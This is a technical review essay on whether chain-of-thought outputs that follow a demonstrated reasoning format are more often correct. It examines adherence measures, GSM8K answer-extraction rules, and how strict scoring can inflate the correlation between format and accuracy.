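# Whether following a demonstrated reasoning format predicts correct answers in chain-of-thought prompting

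## Chain-of-thought demonstrations and what it means to follow their format

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. In the original version of the method, the prompt contains a few worked examples followed by the new question. The model's continuation then usually has the same format as the examples, with some short sentences of working and a closing phrase that gives the result. A reader can easily see whether an output follows that format, but checking the result takes more work, and for a hard question the reader may be unable to do it. It would therefore be useful to know whether outputs that follow the format more closely are also correct more often.

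### Prompting with and without examples

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with a problem about tennis balls. Roger has five balls and buys two more cans with three balls in each. How many does he have now? The worked answer starts with his 5 balls, calculates that the two cans hold 6, and ends with "5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11." The prompt then gives a new question, in which a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more, and asks how many it has now. The model writes "So they had 23 - 20 = 3", adds the six new apples to get 9, and ends with "The answer is 9." When the example contains only the question and the final answer, the model answers the same new question with 27.

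A worked example with a question, reasoning, and an answer is called a demonstration. The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is the chain, and the fixed phrase that states the result is the answer line. Prompting with demonstrations is called few-shot prompting, whether or not the demonstrations contain chains.

For arithmetic, Wei and colleagues wrote eight demonstrations by hand and used the same eight on four sets of word problems. One set was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems that most of the later research also uses. PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 17.9% of the GSM8K problems with plain question-and-answer demonstrations and 56.9% with chains added. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM did slightly worse with chains, falling from 4.9% to 4.1%. Small models generally wrote chains that Wei and colleagues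 describe as "fluent but illogical". So at least some models could write text that looked like step-by-step reasoning while they were still too small to benefit from it.

Zero-shot prompting includes no demonstrations, so the output cannot follow a demonstrated format, however tidy it is. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put "Let's think step by step" after the question. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, compared with 48.7% for a prompt with eight chain-of-thought demonstrations. Because the model has no layout to copy, its answer can appear anywhere and in any form. Kojima and colleagues therefore used a second prompt, which gave the model its own reasoning back, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Few-shot prompts can skip this step because every demonstration already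 ends in a form that a program can read.

### What an output can copy

"Format" covers several things, and an output can copy some of them without the others.

The answer line is the plainest part of the format. The apple answer ends exactly as the tennis-ball demonstration does, apart from the number. Models readily copy this ending. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), whose method samples many chains for one question and compares their answers, reports that most outputs give reasoning followed by "The answer is X" when the prompt uses that form.

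Another part of the format is the step pattern, the repeated shape of the reasoning steps. In arithmetic, a step takes known quantities, applies an operation and yields a new quantity that the next step can use. "5 + 6 = 11" has this shape, and so do both calculations about the apples. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) writes the pattern as a formula and counts matches to it. The step pattern is copied less exactly than the answer line. The tennis-ball chain does its first calculation in words, while the apple chain writes both of its calculations as equations. Whether this difference counts as a departure from the format depends on the measure used.

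A good output often needs a different number of steps from the demonstrations. Of the eight arithmetic demonstrations, three need one calculation and five need two. In the shortest, three cars are in a parking lot, two more arrive, and the only calculation is "3 + 2 = 5". GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, so an output that kept to the demonstrated length would stop too early on many of them. Wei and colleagues tested length separately on a toy task, joining the last letters of the words in a name, with demonstrations that used two-word names. PaLM 540B was almost perfect on new two-word names and could extend the pattern to longer ones, though its accuracy fell to 94.8% on three words and 63.0% on four.

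Wording and style can vary more freely. Two of the paper's co-authors wrote their own chains for the same arithmetic questions, and the writer of the original set also produced a terser one. With LaMDA 137B, an older Google model, accuracy on GSM8K was 14.3% with the original chains, 15.5% and 17.6% with the co-authors' versions, and 11.1% with the terse ones. Demonstrations without chains gave 6.5%, so changing the style moved the score by a few points but kept much of the gain. Some other tasks were more sensitive to style. In a coin-flip task, where the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after people flip it or leave it alone, accuracy ranged from 99.6% with one author's chains to 71.4% with another's.

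The last part of a demonstration is its content, meaning the numbers, facts and method. An output should not copy most of this. The apple question has different numbers from the tennis ball demonstration and calls for subtraction instead of multiplication. One of the coin-flip errors that Wei and colleagues print looks like a case of copying too much. The coin starts heads up, and neither Kristian nor Dallas flips it. LaMDA 137B wrote "The coin was flipped by Kristian", counted one flip, noted that one is an odd number and concluded that the coin was tails up. This matches, sentence for sentence, the chain used in four of the eight demonstrations, where one person flips the coin and another does not. One of the other four demonstrations has no flips, and its chain would have given the right answer.

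Other researchers divide a demonstration differently. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) splits it into "bridging objects", which a model must pass through to reach the answer, and "language templates", the words around them. In arithmetic, the bridging objects are the numbers and equations. *Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) uses three parts: symbols (such as the numbers), patterns (such as the equations containing the numbers) and text (everything else). The line "5 + 6 = 11" is entirely a bridging object under the first scheme, but a mixture of symbols and pattern under the second. Two studies can therefore both conclude that format matters while referring to different parts of the same line. A figure for adherence, the extent to which an output reproduces the demonstrated format, means little unless the paper states how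 it was measured.

### Validity, instructions and faithfulness

A chain follows a format if it has the right shape, and it is valid if each step follows from the question and earlier steps. A chain can follow the format and reach the right answer without being valid. One GSM8K problem has 36 penguins sunbathing. A third of them go for a swim, another third go into a cave to eat, and the problem asks how many remain. LaMDA 137B calculated that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then wrote "The answer is 12." The answer is correct because 36 - 12 - 12 = 12, but the chain never subtracts anything, and the last 12 it calculates is the number of penguins in the cave. Wei and colleagues label the answer correct by chance.

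Wei and colleagues checked 50 correct GSM8K outputs by hand and found that wrong reasoning rarely led to the right answer. The conference version of their paper reports two such cases, and the appendix of the longer version reports one. They explain that a free-form number is hard to guess by luck. They found that wrong reasoning was much more likely to reach the right answer on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A link between following the format and answering correctly is therefore weaker evidence of valid reasoning on those tasks than on arithmetic.

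Following a demonstrated format also differs from following a written instruction about format. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) includes a GSM8K prompt with no demonstrations that tells the model to finish with the words "The answer is" and a number. An output that complies looks just like one that has copied the tennis-ball example. Some prompts contain both demonstrations and an instruction. EvalScope, a tool for testing models, has a GSM8K template that gives examples and then tells the model to put its final answer in a typeset box. If the examples in such a prompt end with a plain answer line, an output that boxes its answer departs from the demonstrations, and a strict measure of adherence would penalize it for following the instruction.

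When demonstrations conflict with an instruction, models do not always follow the same one. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports that Camassa and Shiller, also in 2026, found that models can shift from following an instruction to following the pattern once enough demonstrations contradict it. Scores on standard capability tests were poor predictors of which models would shift, so close copying of demonstrations is a doubtful sign of general ability.

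A chain is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which neither following the format nor reasoning validly guarantees. In one variant that Wei and colleagues tested, every demonstration gives the answer before the reasoning. An output can follow this format exactly and reason validly throughout, but the written steps cannot have produced the answer because they came after it. Accuracy with this variant was no better than without chains. LaMDA 137B solved 6.1% of GSM8K with the answer first, compared with 14.3% with the reasoning first. On joining last letters, its accuracy fell from 77.5% with the reasoning first to zero with the answer first.

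These averages suggest that the steps help the model answer correctly when they come before the answer, but they do not establish that any particular answer came from the steps above it. Wei and colleagues leave open which computations inside a model support an answer.

### How a program marks the answers

Almost every accuracy figure in this field comes from an automatic marker, so it matters what the marker checks. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems written by people, with about 7,500 for training models and the rest for testing them. The problems need only basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The reference solution calculates that there are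 8 dozen cookies, which is 96 cookies, or 6 for each person.

The marking program ignores nearly all of that. It finds the final answer in the model's output and records whether it matches the answer in the key (here, 6). *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* takes the first number after "The answer is" as the final answer. For the apple question, the program would find that phrase, read the 9 and mark the output correct. Kojima and colleagues use the same phrase, with a fallback that searches from the end of the output for a possible answer. More recent tools also vary in how they find the answer. XTuner's GSM8K marker, for example, has a strict setting that accepts only a number in a prescribed form and a flexible one that takes the last number it finds.

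The chain itself earns no credit or penalty. Wang and colleagues point out that a chain with a single slip in its last step scores zero, while a wrong or incomplete chain that happens to reach the right number gets full marks. The penguin answer counts as a success. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method, which labels solutions right or wrong by their final answers. Below, "accuracy" means agreement with the answer key, under whatever rule a study used to read the answer from the output.

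### The argument from format to answer

A reader with a well-formed chain and no answer key might reason from the format to the answer. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Adherence is measurable. Some stated procedure can determine how far an output reproduces the demonstrated format.
2. Prompts that produce more adherence also produce higher accuracy.
3. The relation in (2) is not an artefact of scoring.
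4. The relation also holds among single answers. Under one and the same prompt, outputs that follow the format are right more often than outputs that do not.

If all four premises hold, the reader may take a well-formed chain as some evidence of a right answer. Yang and colleagues report the kind of strong correlation that (2) describes. If the measure and scoring are sound, (4) alone would be enough for the reader, but (2) is included because that finding makes (4) seem plausible.

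Premise (3) is there because of the reading rules. If a marker accepts an answer only in the demonstrated form, the right number in any other form counts as wrong. Accuracy would then rise with adherence even if the reasoning had not improved.

The gap between (2) and (4) is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that prompt A yields 90 well-formed outputs out of 100 and 60 right answers, while prompt B yields 40 well-formed outputs and 30 right answers. Across the two prompts, more adherence goes with more accuracy. But the right answers under A could consist of 54 from the 90 well-formed outputs and 6 from the other 10, which is 60% in each group. Under B they could be 12 out of 40 and 18 out of 60, or 30% in each. A reader who knows which prompt was in use then learns nothing from the format. Someone who sees all 200 outputs mixed together would still find the well-formed ones right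 more often (51% against 34%), but only because a well-formed output is more likely to have come from the better prompt. What (4) requires is

P(right | follows the format, given prompt) > P(right | does not follow it, same prompt),

and no comparison of averages between prompts can establish that.

The errors that Wei and colleagues print give some reason to doubt (4). They show five wrong chains by LaMDA 137B on GSM8K, and all five end with the answer line. In one, the problem is to find the total number of instructions in two recipes, one with 20 and the other with twice as many. The chain calculates that the second recipe has 40 instructions and stops there, with "The answer is 40." Five examples chosen to illustrate types of error can't establish how often wrong chains end this way, but they make it unlikely that the answer line alone could separate right answers from wrong ones. Any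 measure that might do so probably has to take the steps into account.

People who write prompts need a further premise:

5. The format helps to cause right answers.

If easy questions tend to produce both tidy chains and correct answers, a tidy chain can help a reader decide which answers to trust, even if the tidiness contributes nothing to accuracy. In that case, changing the prompt to produce tidier chains would not make the answers more accurate. A format might also raise average accuracy a great deal without helping a reader pick out errors, if nearly every output under that prompt follows it and the wrong outputs are as well formed as the right ones.

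## The correlation between adherence and accuracy across prompts

The evidence for premises (1) and (2) comes mostly from one experiment. Yang and colleagues devised a test of adherence, applied it to GSM8K outputs under several prompts, and found that the prompts with more passing outputs also had higher accuracy. The correlation was strong in all five models for which they reported it, but it is based on a handful of prompts, most of which came from other tasks. Its meaning depends on what the test counts as adherence and why some prompts did badly.

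### The models and the borrowed prompts

The study covers three of Meta's Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion. Every prompt had four demonstrations. The models used greedy decoding, taking the most probable next token (a word or part of one) at every step, so the same prompt and question always produce the same output. Generation stopped after 300 tokens. A program extracted the answers using regular expressions, which are text search patterns. Yang and colleagues published the work in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, in July 2026.

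LLaMA3.1-8B solved 17.7% of GSM8K with plain question-and-answer demonstrations and 77.7% with demonstrations that included reasoning chains. But comparing two kinds of prompt can't show whether accuracy rises steadily with adherence. Testing that requires prompts that produce different degrees of adherence.

Yang and colleagues got this variation by using prompts from one dataset on questions from another. Their appendix contains eight sets of chain-of-thought demonstrations, most adapted from Wei and colleagues. One set is for Sports, a dataset of questions about whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. In a typical demonstration, the sentence is "Kyle Palmieri was called for slashing". The chain identifies Palmieri as a hockey player, connects slashing with hockey, and ends "So the answer is yes." In the transfer experiment, a model reads four such demonstrations and is then given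 a GSM8K problem, such as one about cookies.

### Counting shared keywords

The researchers looked at individual words before testing whole outputs. They listed four kinds of keyword: time words such as "then" and "so", action words and signs such as "add" and "=", words for people and places, and numbers. For each output, they counted how many of its keywords also occurred in the prompt and how many occurred in the question.

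Time and action words in the outputs tended to match the demonstrations, while numbers tended to match the question, especially in arithmetic and date problems. In "23 - 20 = 3", for example, the minus and equals signs also appear in the demonstrations, but 23 and 20 come from the question. Questions that require outside knowledge, including those in Sports, shared fewer keywords with the outputs, presumably because they do not contain the facts needed for the reasoning. These patterns are consistent with a model copying the format of the demonstrations and filling it in with details from the question.

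Models may not have copied the words their outputs share with the demonstrations, though, since almost any solution to a word problem contains an equals sign and a "so", whether or not the model has seen a demonstration. Hao Yang, the first author, later tested this with different co-authors by comparing few-shot outputs with zero-shot ones. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that connecting words such as "So", "Then" and "Therefore" became much more common on GSM8K when the prompt contained demonstrations, even demonstrations from another task, while verbs became less common. Models do seem to pick up connecting words from the examples, although this is little evidence of whether their answers are right.

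### A three-part test of adherence

For whole outputs, Yang and colleagues started from the step pattern, written as a formula with the answer line at the end:

known entities → operation → new entities, followed by an answer statement.

The procedure in their appendix is simpler than this formula. For an arithmetic problem it has three parts:

1. Extract the entities from the input. In arithmetic these are the numbers.
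2. Look for an intermediate step, meaning an entity in the output that was not in the input.
3. Look for the phrase "the answer is" at the end of the output.

An output counts as adherent only if it meets all the conditions. A prompt's adherence, called the "Imitation Count", is the number of adherent outputs it produces.

The test is easy to run by hand. Take an invented problem in which a baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls and sells 9 of the rolls. The known numbers are 4, 6 and 9, and the right answer is 15. Here are three invented outputs:

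- Output A: "The baker made 4 * 6 = 24 rolls. After selling 9, the baker had 24 - 9 = 15. So the answer is 15."
- Output B: "The baker made 4 * 6 = 26 rolls. After selling 9, the baker had 26 - 9 = 17. So the answer is 17."
- Output C: "The baker made 4 * 6 = 24 rolls. After selling 9, the baker had 24 - 9 = 15. That leaves 15 rolls."

| Output | New numbers | Ends with the phrase | Adherent | Right |
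|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24, 15 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 26, 17 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 24, 15 | no | no | yes |

Output B passes because the appendix describes no check on the arithmetic. Output C contains the same calculations as A and fails only because of its last sentence. Wei and colleagues print an incorrect chain that stops at 40 instructions instead of adding the two recipes together. That chain would also pass, since 40 is a new number and the answer line is present.

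If the procedure works exactly as the appendix describes, it produces some odder results. The bare output "The answer is 15" passes with no reasoning, because 15 is not in the question. A sound solution to a problem in which a child gives away 4 of 8 marbles could fail, because "8 - 4 = 4" introduces no new number. For coin flips and last letters, where new entities rarely arise, the program counts verbs such as "is", "was" and "flips" and requires more than four. A perfect chain for a four-word name passes with six of these verbs, but the same chain for a two-word name has only four and fails.

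Premise (1) therefore holds in the narrow sense that there is a stated procedure that a program can run. The procedure roughly detects outputs that contain a new number and a stock ending. Odd cases, such as bare answers and unusual endings, may matter little over a large test set if they are equally rare under every prompt. They matter more if one prompt produces many of them and another produces few.

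### The result on GSM8K

On GSM8K, the Pearson correlation between Imitation Count and accuracy across prompts ranged from r = 0.75 to r = 0.92, depending on the model. A straight line accounts for 57% to 84% of the variation in accuracy between prompts (R² = 0.57 to 0.84). The correlation was statistically significant for four of the five models. GSM8K's own prompt and the Date prompt, whose reasoning chains count days and weeks, produced high adherence and good accuracy. The Sports prompt produced low adherence and poor accuracy.

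Yang and colleagues interpret this in terms of the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token. In their view, a demonstrated template rules out most continuations and guides the model from known quantities to new ones and then to an answer. They call chain-of-thought prompting a possible "decoding space pruner". They add that the structure appears to matter more than whether the steps are logically correct, which would explain why demonstrations with invalid reasoning can still work.

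The correlation does not establish that last claim. Testing whether structure matters more than correctness requires measuring both and comparing them. The adherence test measures only structure, so the GSM8K result is equally compatible with valid steps mattering a great deal. Experiments that alter the demonstrations give better evidence on this question.

Their other support for the pruning account is a measurement of entropy. Entropy is a number for how spread out a set of probabilities is:

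H = −Σ p log p.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the answer options. With five options at 20% each, it is 2.32 bits. If one option has 90% and the other four share the rest equally, it falls to 0.67 bits. Yang and colleagues calculated entropy at the point where the model chooses its answer, on three datasets with fixed options: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Sports and Coin Flip. Entropy was substantially lower with chain-of-thought prompting than without it, and lower for right answers than for wrong ones.

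This fits the pruning account, but the low entropy may show only that the model is repeating what it has just worked out. Once a chain has stated that the coin came up tails, "no" is almost certain to follow "So the answer is", even if the chain miscounted the flips. The measurement also compares prompts with chains to prompts without them, on datasets other than GSM8K. It does not show that, of two chain-of-thought prompts, the one with higher adherence leaves the model with fewer plausible continuations, which would be needed to connect it to the correlation.

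### How many points the correlation has

Each point in the correlation represents one prompt's number of adherent outputs and average accuracy. The GSM8K test set has more than a thousand questions, so the position of each point is fairly precise, but more questions would not add more points. The R² of 0.84 describes variation between prompt averages, so it does not mean that the format accounts for 84% of what makes a single answer right.

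The text describes the plotted prompts as the GSM8K original and "several" transferred ones. The significance results narrow this down. Whether a correlation is significant depends on r and on the number of points n, through

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

On the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, r has to reach 0.707 with eight points and 0.754 with seven, so a correlation of 0.75 would have been significant with eight prompts. If all five models had the same number of prompts, the one correlation that was not significant must be the weakest, so each model had at most seven prompts. Each must also have had more than four, because with four even r = 0.92 would not be significant. That leaves five, six or seven prompts per model, although the appendix contains eight sets.

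With so few points, the true correlation could be very different from the observed one. A standard way to get a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), a quantity with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.75 and seven prompts, z is 0.973 and the standard error is 0.5. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.007 to 1.953, and converting back gives correlations from −0.01 to 0.96. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

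| Prompts | 95% interval for r = 0.75 | 95% interval for r = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.39 to 0.98 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
| 6 | −0.16 to 0.97 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| 7 | −0.01 to 0.96 | 0.54 to 0.99 |

The strongest correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be moderate. The weakest is compatible with anything from no relation to an almost perfect one. Missing significance is not in itself strong evidence against a relation. With seven prompts, the p-value for r = 0.75 is about 0.05, and a slightly different result would have been significant. The intervals are also somewhat optimistic, since they treat the prompts as a random sample from a wider population, when they came from whichever datasets were in the study.

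One unusual prompt can produce a correlation this large. Suppose six prompts have adherence of 80%, 90% or 100% and accuracy of 65% or 75%, in every combination. The correlation is zero. Adding a seventh prompt with 40% adherence and 30% accuracy raises r to 0.87. These numbers are invented, but the experiment does include one prompt, Sports, that did badly on both measures. Recalculating the correlation with each prompt left out in turn would show whether it depends on any single prompt.

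Agreement between the five models is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the models come from two families and answered the same questions under the same few prompts. If the Sports prompt is unhelpful for arithmetic, it will probably be unhelpful for all five, and that one prompt will then have produced all five high correlations.

### Prompts that fit the task

A prompt from another task may lower adherence and accuracy for separate reasons. The Sports demonstrations contain no numbers or calculations and always end in yes or no. After four of them, a model may be less likely to write out intermediate quantities, which lowers its Imitation Count, and less likely to treat the next question as a multi-step calculation, which lowers its accuracy. The match between prompt and task would then be a common cause of both, and making the output follow the demonstrated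 format more closely would not improve accuracy.

The demonstrations also differ in the type of answer. Of the eight sets, only those for GSM8K and SVAMP (another set of arithmetic word problems) end in a plain number. AQuA's end in a letter such as "(a)", Date's in a date, Bamboogle's in a name or a word such as "shot" or "no", and the last-letters task's in a string such as "mell". A model that copies any of these other endings too closely will get a GSM8K problem wrong, however good its reasoning is.

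The measure itself has a problem, because on GSM8K the test checks for new numbers whichever prompt the model was given. A model given the Sports prompt might answer the baker problem with "The baker sells rolls. Selling rolls is part of baking. So the answer is yes." This answer copies the demonstrated format almost perfectly, but it counts as not adherent because it contains no new number. If the model instead ignores the style of the Sports chains, does the arithmetic and ends with "So the answer is 15", its answer counts as adherent. A high Imitation Count under a mismatched prompt can therefore mean that the model departed from the demonstrations to solve the problem.

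Across these prompts, the count measures something closer to whether an output looks like a worked arithmetic solution with a standard ending than to whether it follows its demonstrations. The two are the same for GSM8K's own prompt and nearly the same for SVAMP's, but they can differ for the other prompts, which supply most of the variation. It would not be surprising if outputs that look like worked arithmetic were right more often on arithmetic problems. But premise (2) is about the demonstrated format, so a correlation that depends on mismatched prompts supports it only weakly.

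None of this rules out Yang and colleagues' preferred explanation. A well-matched prompt might improve accuracy by getting the model to write the right kind of steps. The match would then work through the format, and the correlation would look the same. With at most seven prompts from different tasks, there are too few points to adjust for the match statistically. One could instead write a dozen or more prompts for GSM8K alone, all with arithmetic demonstrations but with different layouts, and test whether adherence still predicted accuracy.

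Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim in their analysis than in their limitations section, which is the better guide to what they have shown. In the analysis, they write that the findings "quantitatively validate" their hypothesis and that coherent structure is critical for the gains. In the limitations section, they give the link between adherence and performance as an example of a strong correlation from which one can propose a mechanism, but they say that proving causality remains difficult. They describe the step from observations to conclusions in this kind of research as "often heuristic or suggestive rather than strictly conclusive".

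### Earlier and later studies

No other group seems to have repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same test and a larger set of prompts. The closest result comes from an earlier paper, *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, in which Yang, Zhao and Li (2024) used the same three-part test on 50 questions from each dataset, with the three Gemma 2 models and LLaMA2-13B. They reported that transferred prompts which produced better imitation also led to higher accuracy, and called this unexpected. The two studies share three authors, the same measure and most of their demonstrations, so the 2024 work is better treated as a first version than as independent confirmation.

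The evidence for the correlation is a pair of charts. One shows the number of outputs that imitate the demonstrations, and the caption describes the other as those "also answering correctly". If the second chart counts only outputs that are already in the first, its numbers can never be higher. It could then show at most 10 correct answers for a prompt with 10 imitating outputs, but up to 50 for a prompt with 50, so the two charts would tend to rise together even if imitation made no difference to accuracy. The small samples also add noise. With 50 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. On Coin Flip, Gemma2-9B followed the format on all 50 questions under several prompts, so comparing those prompts can't show whether accuracy varies with adherence.

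A different measure of adherence gives correlations of similar size, but each data point is a model. In *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed a reference chain in the prompt as an example to imitate and scored how closely the model's own chain resembled it. For every pair of steps in a chain, a second model judges whether one step implies the other, contradicts it or is neutral, and a table records the uncertainty of that judgement. The Alignment Score measures how similar the two chains' tables are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the score depends on how the steps relate to each other, an output gets no credit merely for ending with a stock phrase.

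They collected these scores on 1,024 multiple-choice questions for eight models, from Falcon-7B to DeepSeek-R1. Average scores correlated at 0.88 with the models' results on MATH, a set of competition problems, and at 0.83 and 0.87 with two other well-known tests. The correlation with MATH doesn't depend on any single model, since it is 0.89 for the six models that remain after leaving out those with the lowest and highest Alignment Scores. Most likely, general ability is the common cause, because stronger models are better both at following a reference chain and at mathematics. The fit between prompt and task may play the same role in the GSM8K experiment. Compared with a majority vote, choosing the best-aligned of several sampled chains raised the Alignment Score by 8 points on average, but accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points.

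*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* is closer to the original design. It also applies prompts from other tasks to GSM8K, with Gemma2-9B, Gemma2-27B and LLaMA3.1-8B, but it measures the average number of reasoning verbs in an output. Accuracy rose with the number of verbs up to a point and then fell. If adherence behaves similarly, a linear correlation would depend on which prompts were studied, since prompts that were all past the peak would give a negative one. Some of the mismatched prompts were nearly as accurate as GSM8K's own prompt and much more accurate than zero-shot prompting. The paper takes this as a sign that structure matters more than content. The result also means that a mismatch does not always do much harm, so the common-cause explanation can't depend on every borrowed prompt being bad.

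The two papers also differ on basic accuracy. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, LLaMA3.1-8B scored 26.8% on GSM8K with short hand-written chains, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 77.7% for a model of the same name. The instruction-tuned version scored 77.0% in the later paper, so Yang and colleagues may have used that version. The two evaluation programs may also extract answers differently. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) extracts GSM8K answers in two ways to separate formatting problems from reasoning quality, which matters for any correlation between format and accuracy.

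## How the scoring rule can produce the correlation

Premise (3) requires that the correlation between adherence and accuracy not come from the scoring. Output C in the baker problem shows how it could. Its answer is right, but a program that looks for a number after "the answer is" would mark it wrong. Output C would then lower the prompt's scores for both adherence and accuracy.

Strict reading counts an answer only if it appears in the demonstrated form. Lenient reading accepts it in whatever form the model gave it. Let *a* be the share of outputs that give an answer in the demonstrated form, and *c* the share of those that are right. Then

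strict accuracy = a × c.

Lenient reading also gives credit to the other outputs. If *d* is the share of those that are right,

lenient accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × d.

Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems under each of three prompts, whatever form its answers take. If it uses the demonstrated form in 30%, 60% and 90% of its outputs, strict accuracy is 24%, 48% and 72%, while lenient accuracy stays at 80%. The correlation between adherence and strict accuracy is exactly 1, as it would be for a model that solved only 20% of the problems under every prompt.

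The distortion is large only if *a* varies a lot between prompts. If 97% to 99% of outputs follow the demonstrated form under every prompt, strict reading can change the differences in accuracy by only a few points.

### What is known about the GSM8K experiment

Output C lacks the closing phrase that Yang and colleagues' adherence test requires. Whether it would also be scored as a wrong answer depends on their regular expression. If the expression searches for "the answer is", it would miss the answer in Output C, and part of the correlation would then come from the scoring. If it takes the last number, it would extract 15, and the output would be scored as correct. Estimating how much the scoring inflated the correlation would require knowing how many correct answers the expression missed under each prompt.

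The prompts' shared ending suggests that the inflation was modest. Yang and colleagues edited their chain-of-thought demonstrations for every dataset to end with "So the answer is", so the Sports prompt contained the phrase four times, as did GSM8K's own prompt. If models copied the ending about equally often under every prompt, a strict rule would have rejected a similar share of the right answers under each. Most of the variation in adherence would then have come from the other condition, that the output contain a new number. If a model answers an arithmetic problem with "So the answer is yes" and gives no number, lenient scoring would also mark it wrong.

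The 300-token limit could link the two measures under any reading rule. An output cut off by the limit has no closing phrase and usually no final answer, so it usually fails on both measures. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of such limits on Qwen3-8B's GSM8K outputs. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2% of outputs were cut off and accuracy was 51.55%. With 512 tokens, 3.0% were cut off and accuracy was 92.04%. Given enough room, the model used about 290 tokens on average. Models that copy short demonstrations probably write much less, so the limit may rarely have mattered under GSM8K's own prompt. A borrowed prompt that led to rambling outputs would have scored lower on both measures.

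Outputs that continue past the answer cause a similar problem. Yang and colleagues describe their models as pretrained, and a model without further training to answer questions often goes on to generate another question. Unless the program cuts the text at that point, the closing phrase is no longer at the end, so the output fails the adherence test. The last number may also belong to the new question, in which case even a last-number rule would mark a right answer wrong. Yang and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could check how much these problems matter by rescoring the outputs with a different rule.

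### The same solutions read in two ways

A later GSM8K experiment shows how large the scoring effect can be. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues tested Mathstral-7B, a model tuned for mathematical reasoning, and two less specialized models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They drew 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations at random from the GSM8K training set and averaged results over ten runs.

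GSM8K's own solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, as in "#### 6". The strict rule uses the last occurrence of this pattern in the output. For the lenient reading, the researchers asked the model to return only its final answer, as a single number. Both readings start from the same solutions, so any difference between their accuracy figures comes from how the answer was extracted.

Qwen's results were:

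| Demonstrations | No valid answer under strict reading | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 39.9% | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 16.1% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 4.6% | 81.1% | 84.5% |

Going from one demonstration to sixteen appears to raise Qwen's accuracy by 78.1 percentage points under strict reading, but lowers it by 2.4 points under lenient reading. With one demonstration, Qwen solved most of the problems but did not end its solutions in the demonstrated format. The additional demonstrations showed where to put the hash signs. Pushkin and colleagues call the apparent improvement "misleading" because only compliance with the format improved.

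Lenient reading of this kind gives the model a second turn, in which it could correct a mistake as well as restate its answer. The results suggest that it rarely corrected mistakes. When the prompt also contained a written instruction about the answer format, nearly every output was readable under the strict rule, and strict and lenient accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points for every model. If the second turn had often corrected wrong answers, lenient accuracy should have been clearly higher with that instruction too.

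### Correlations under each reading

Pushkin and colleagues do not report correlations between adherence and accuracy, so the ones below are new calculations from their published averages. Adherence here is the percentage of outputs with a valid answer under strict reading, so it covers only the answer line, not the steps. Each correlation has five points, one for each number of demonstrations, and uses the prompts without the written instruction.

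| Model | Adherence | r with strict accuracy | r with lenient accuracy | Range of lenient accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5% to 95.4% | +0.9997 | −0.40 | 84.5% to 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.7% to 99.0% | +0.9999 | +0.89 | 78.0% to 80.2% |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.7% to 99.3% | +0.997 | +0.21 | 72.0% to 73.0% |

All three strict correlations are higher than the strongest one in Yang and colleagues' experiment, which was 0.92. For Qwen, the correlation falls to −0.40 when the same solutions are scored leniently. Chance could easily produce a correlation of −0.40 with five data points, so it is not evidence that adherence does harm. But the change does show that a correlation of almost 1 can come entirely from the scoring.

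The formula for strict accuracy explains why the correlations in the first column are so close to 1. A straight line fitted to Qwen's strict results has a slope of 0.86 and passes almost through zero, so every ten additional outputs in the demonstrated form come with about 8.6 more answers scored correct. This is the slope we would expect if Qwen solved about 86% of the problems regardless of format. Llama's line has a slope of 0.80, close to its average lenient accuracy of 79%.

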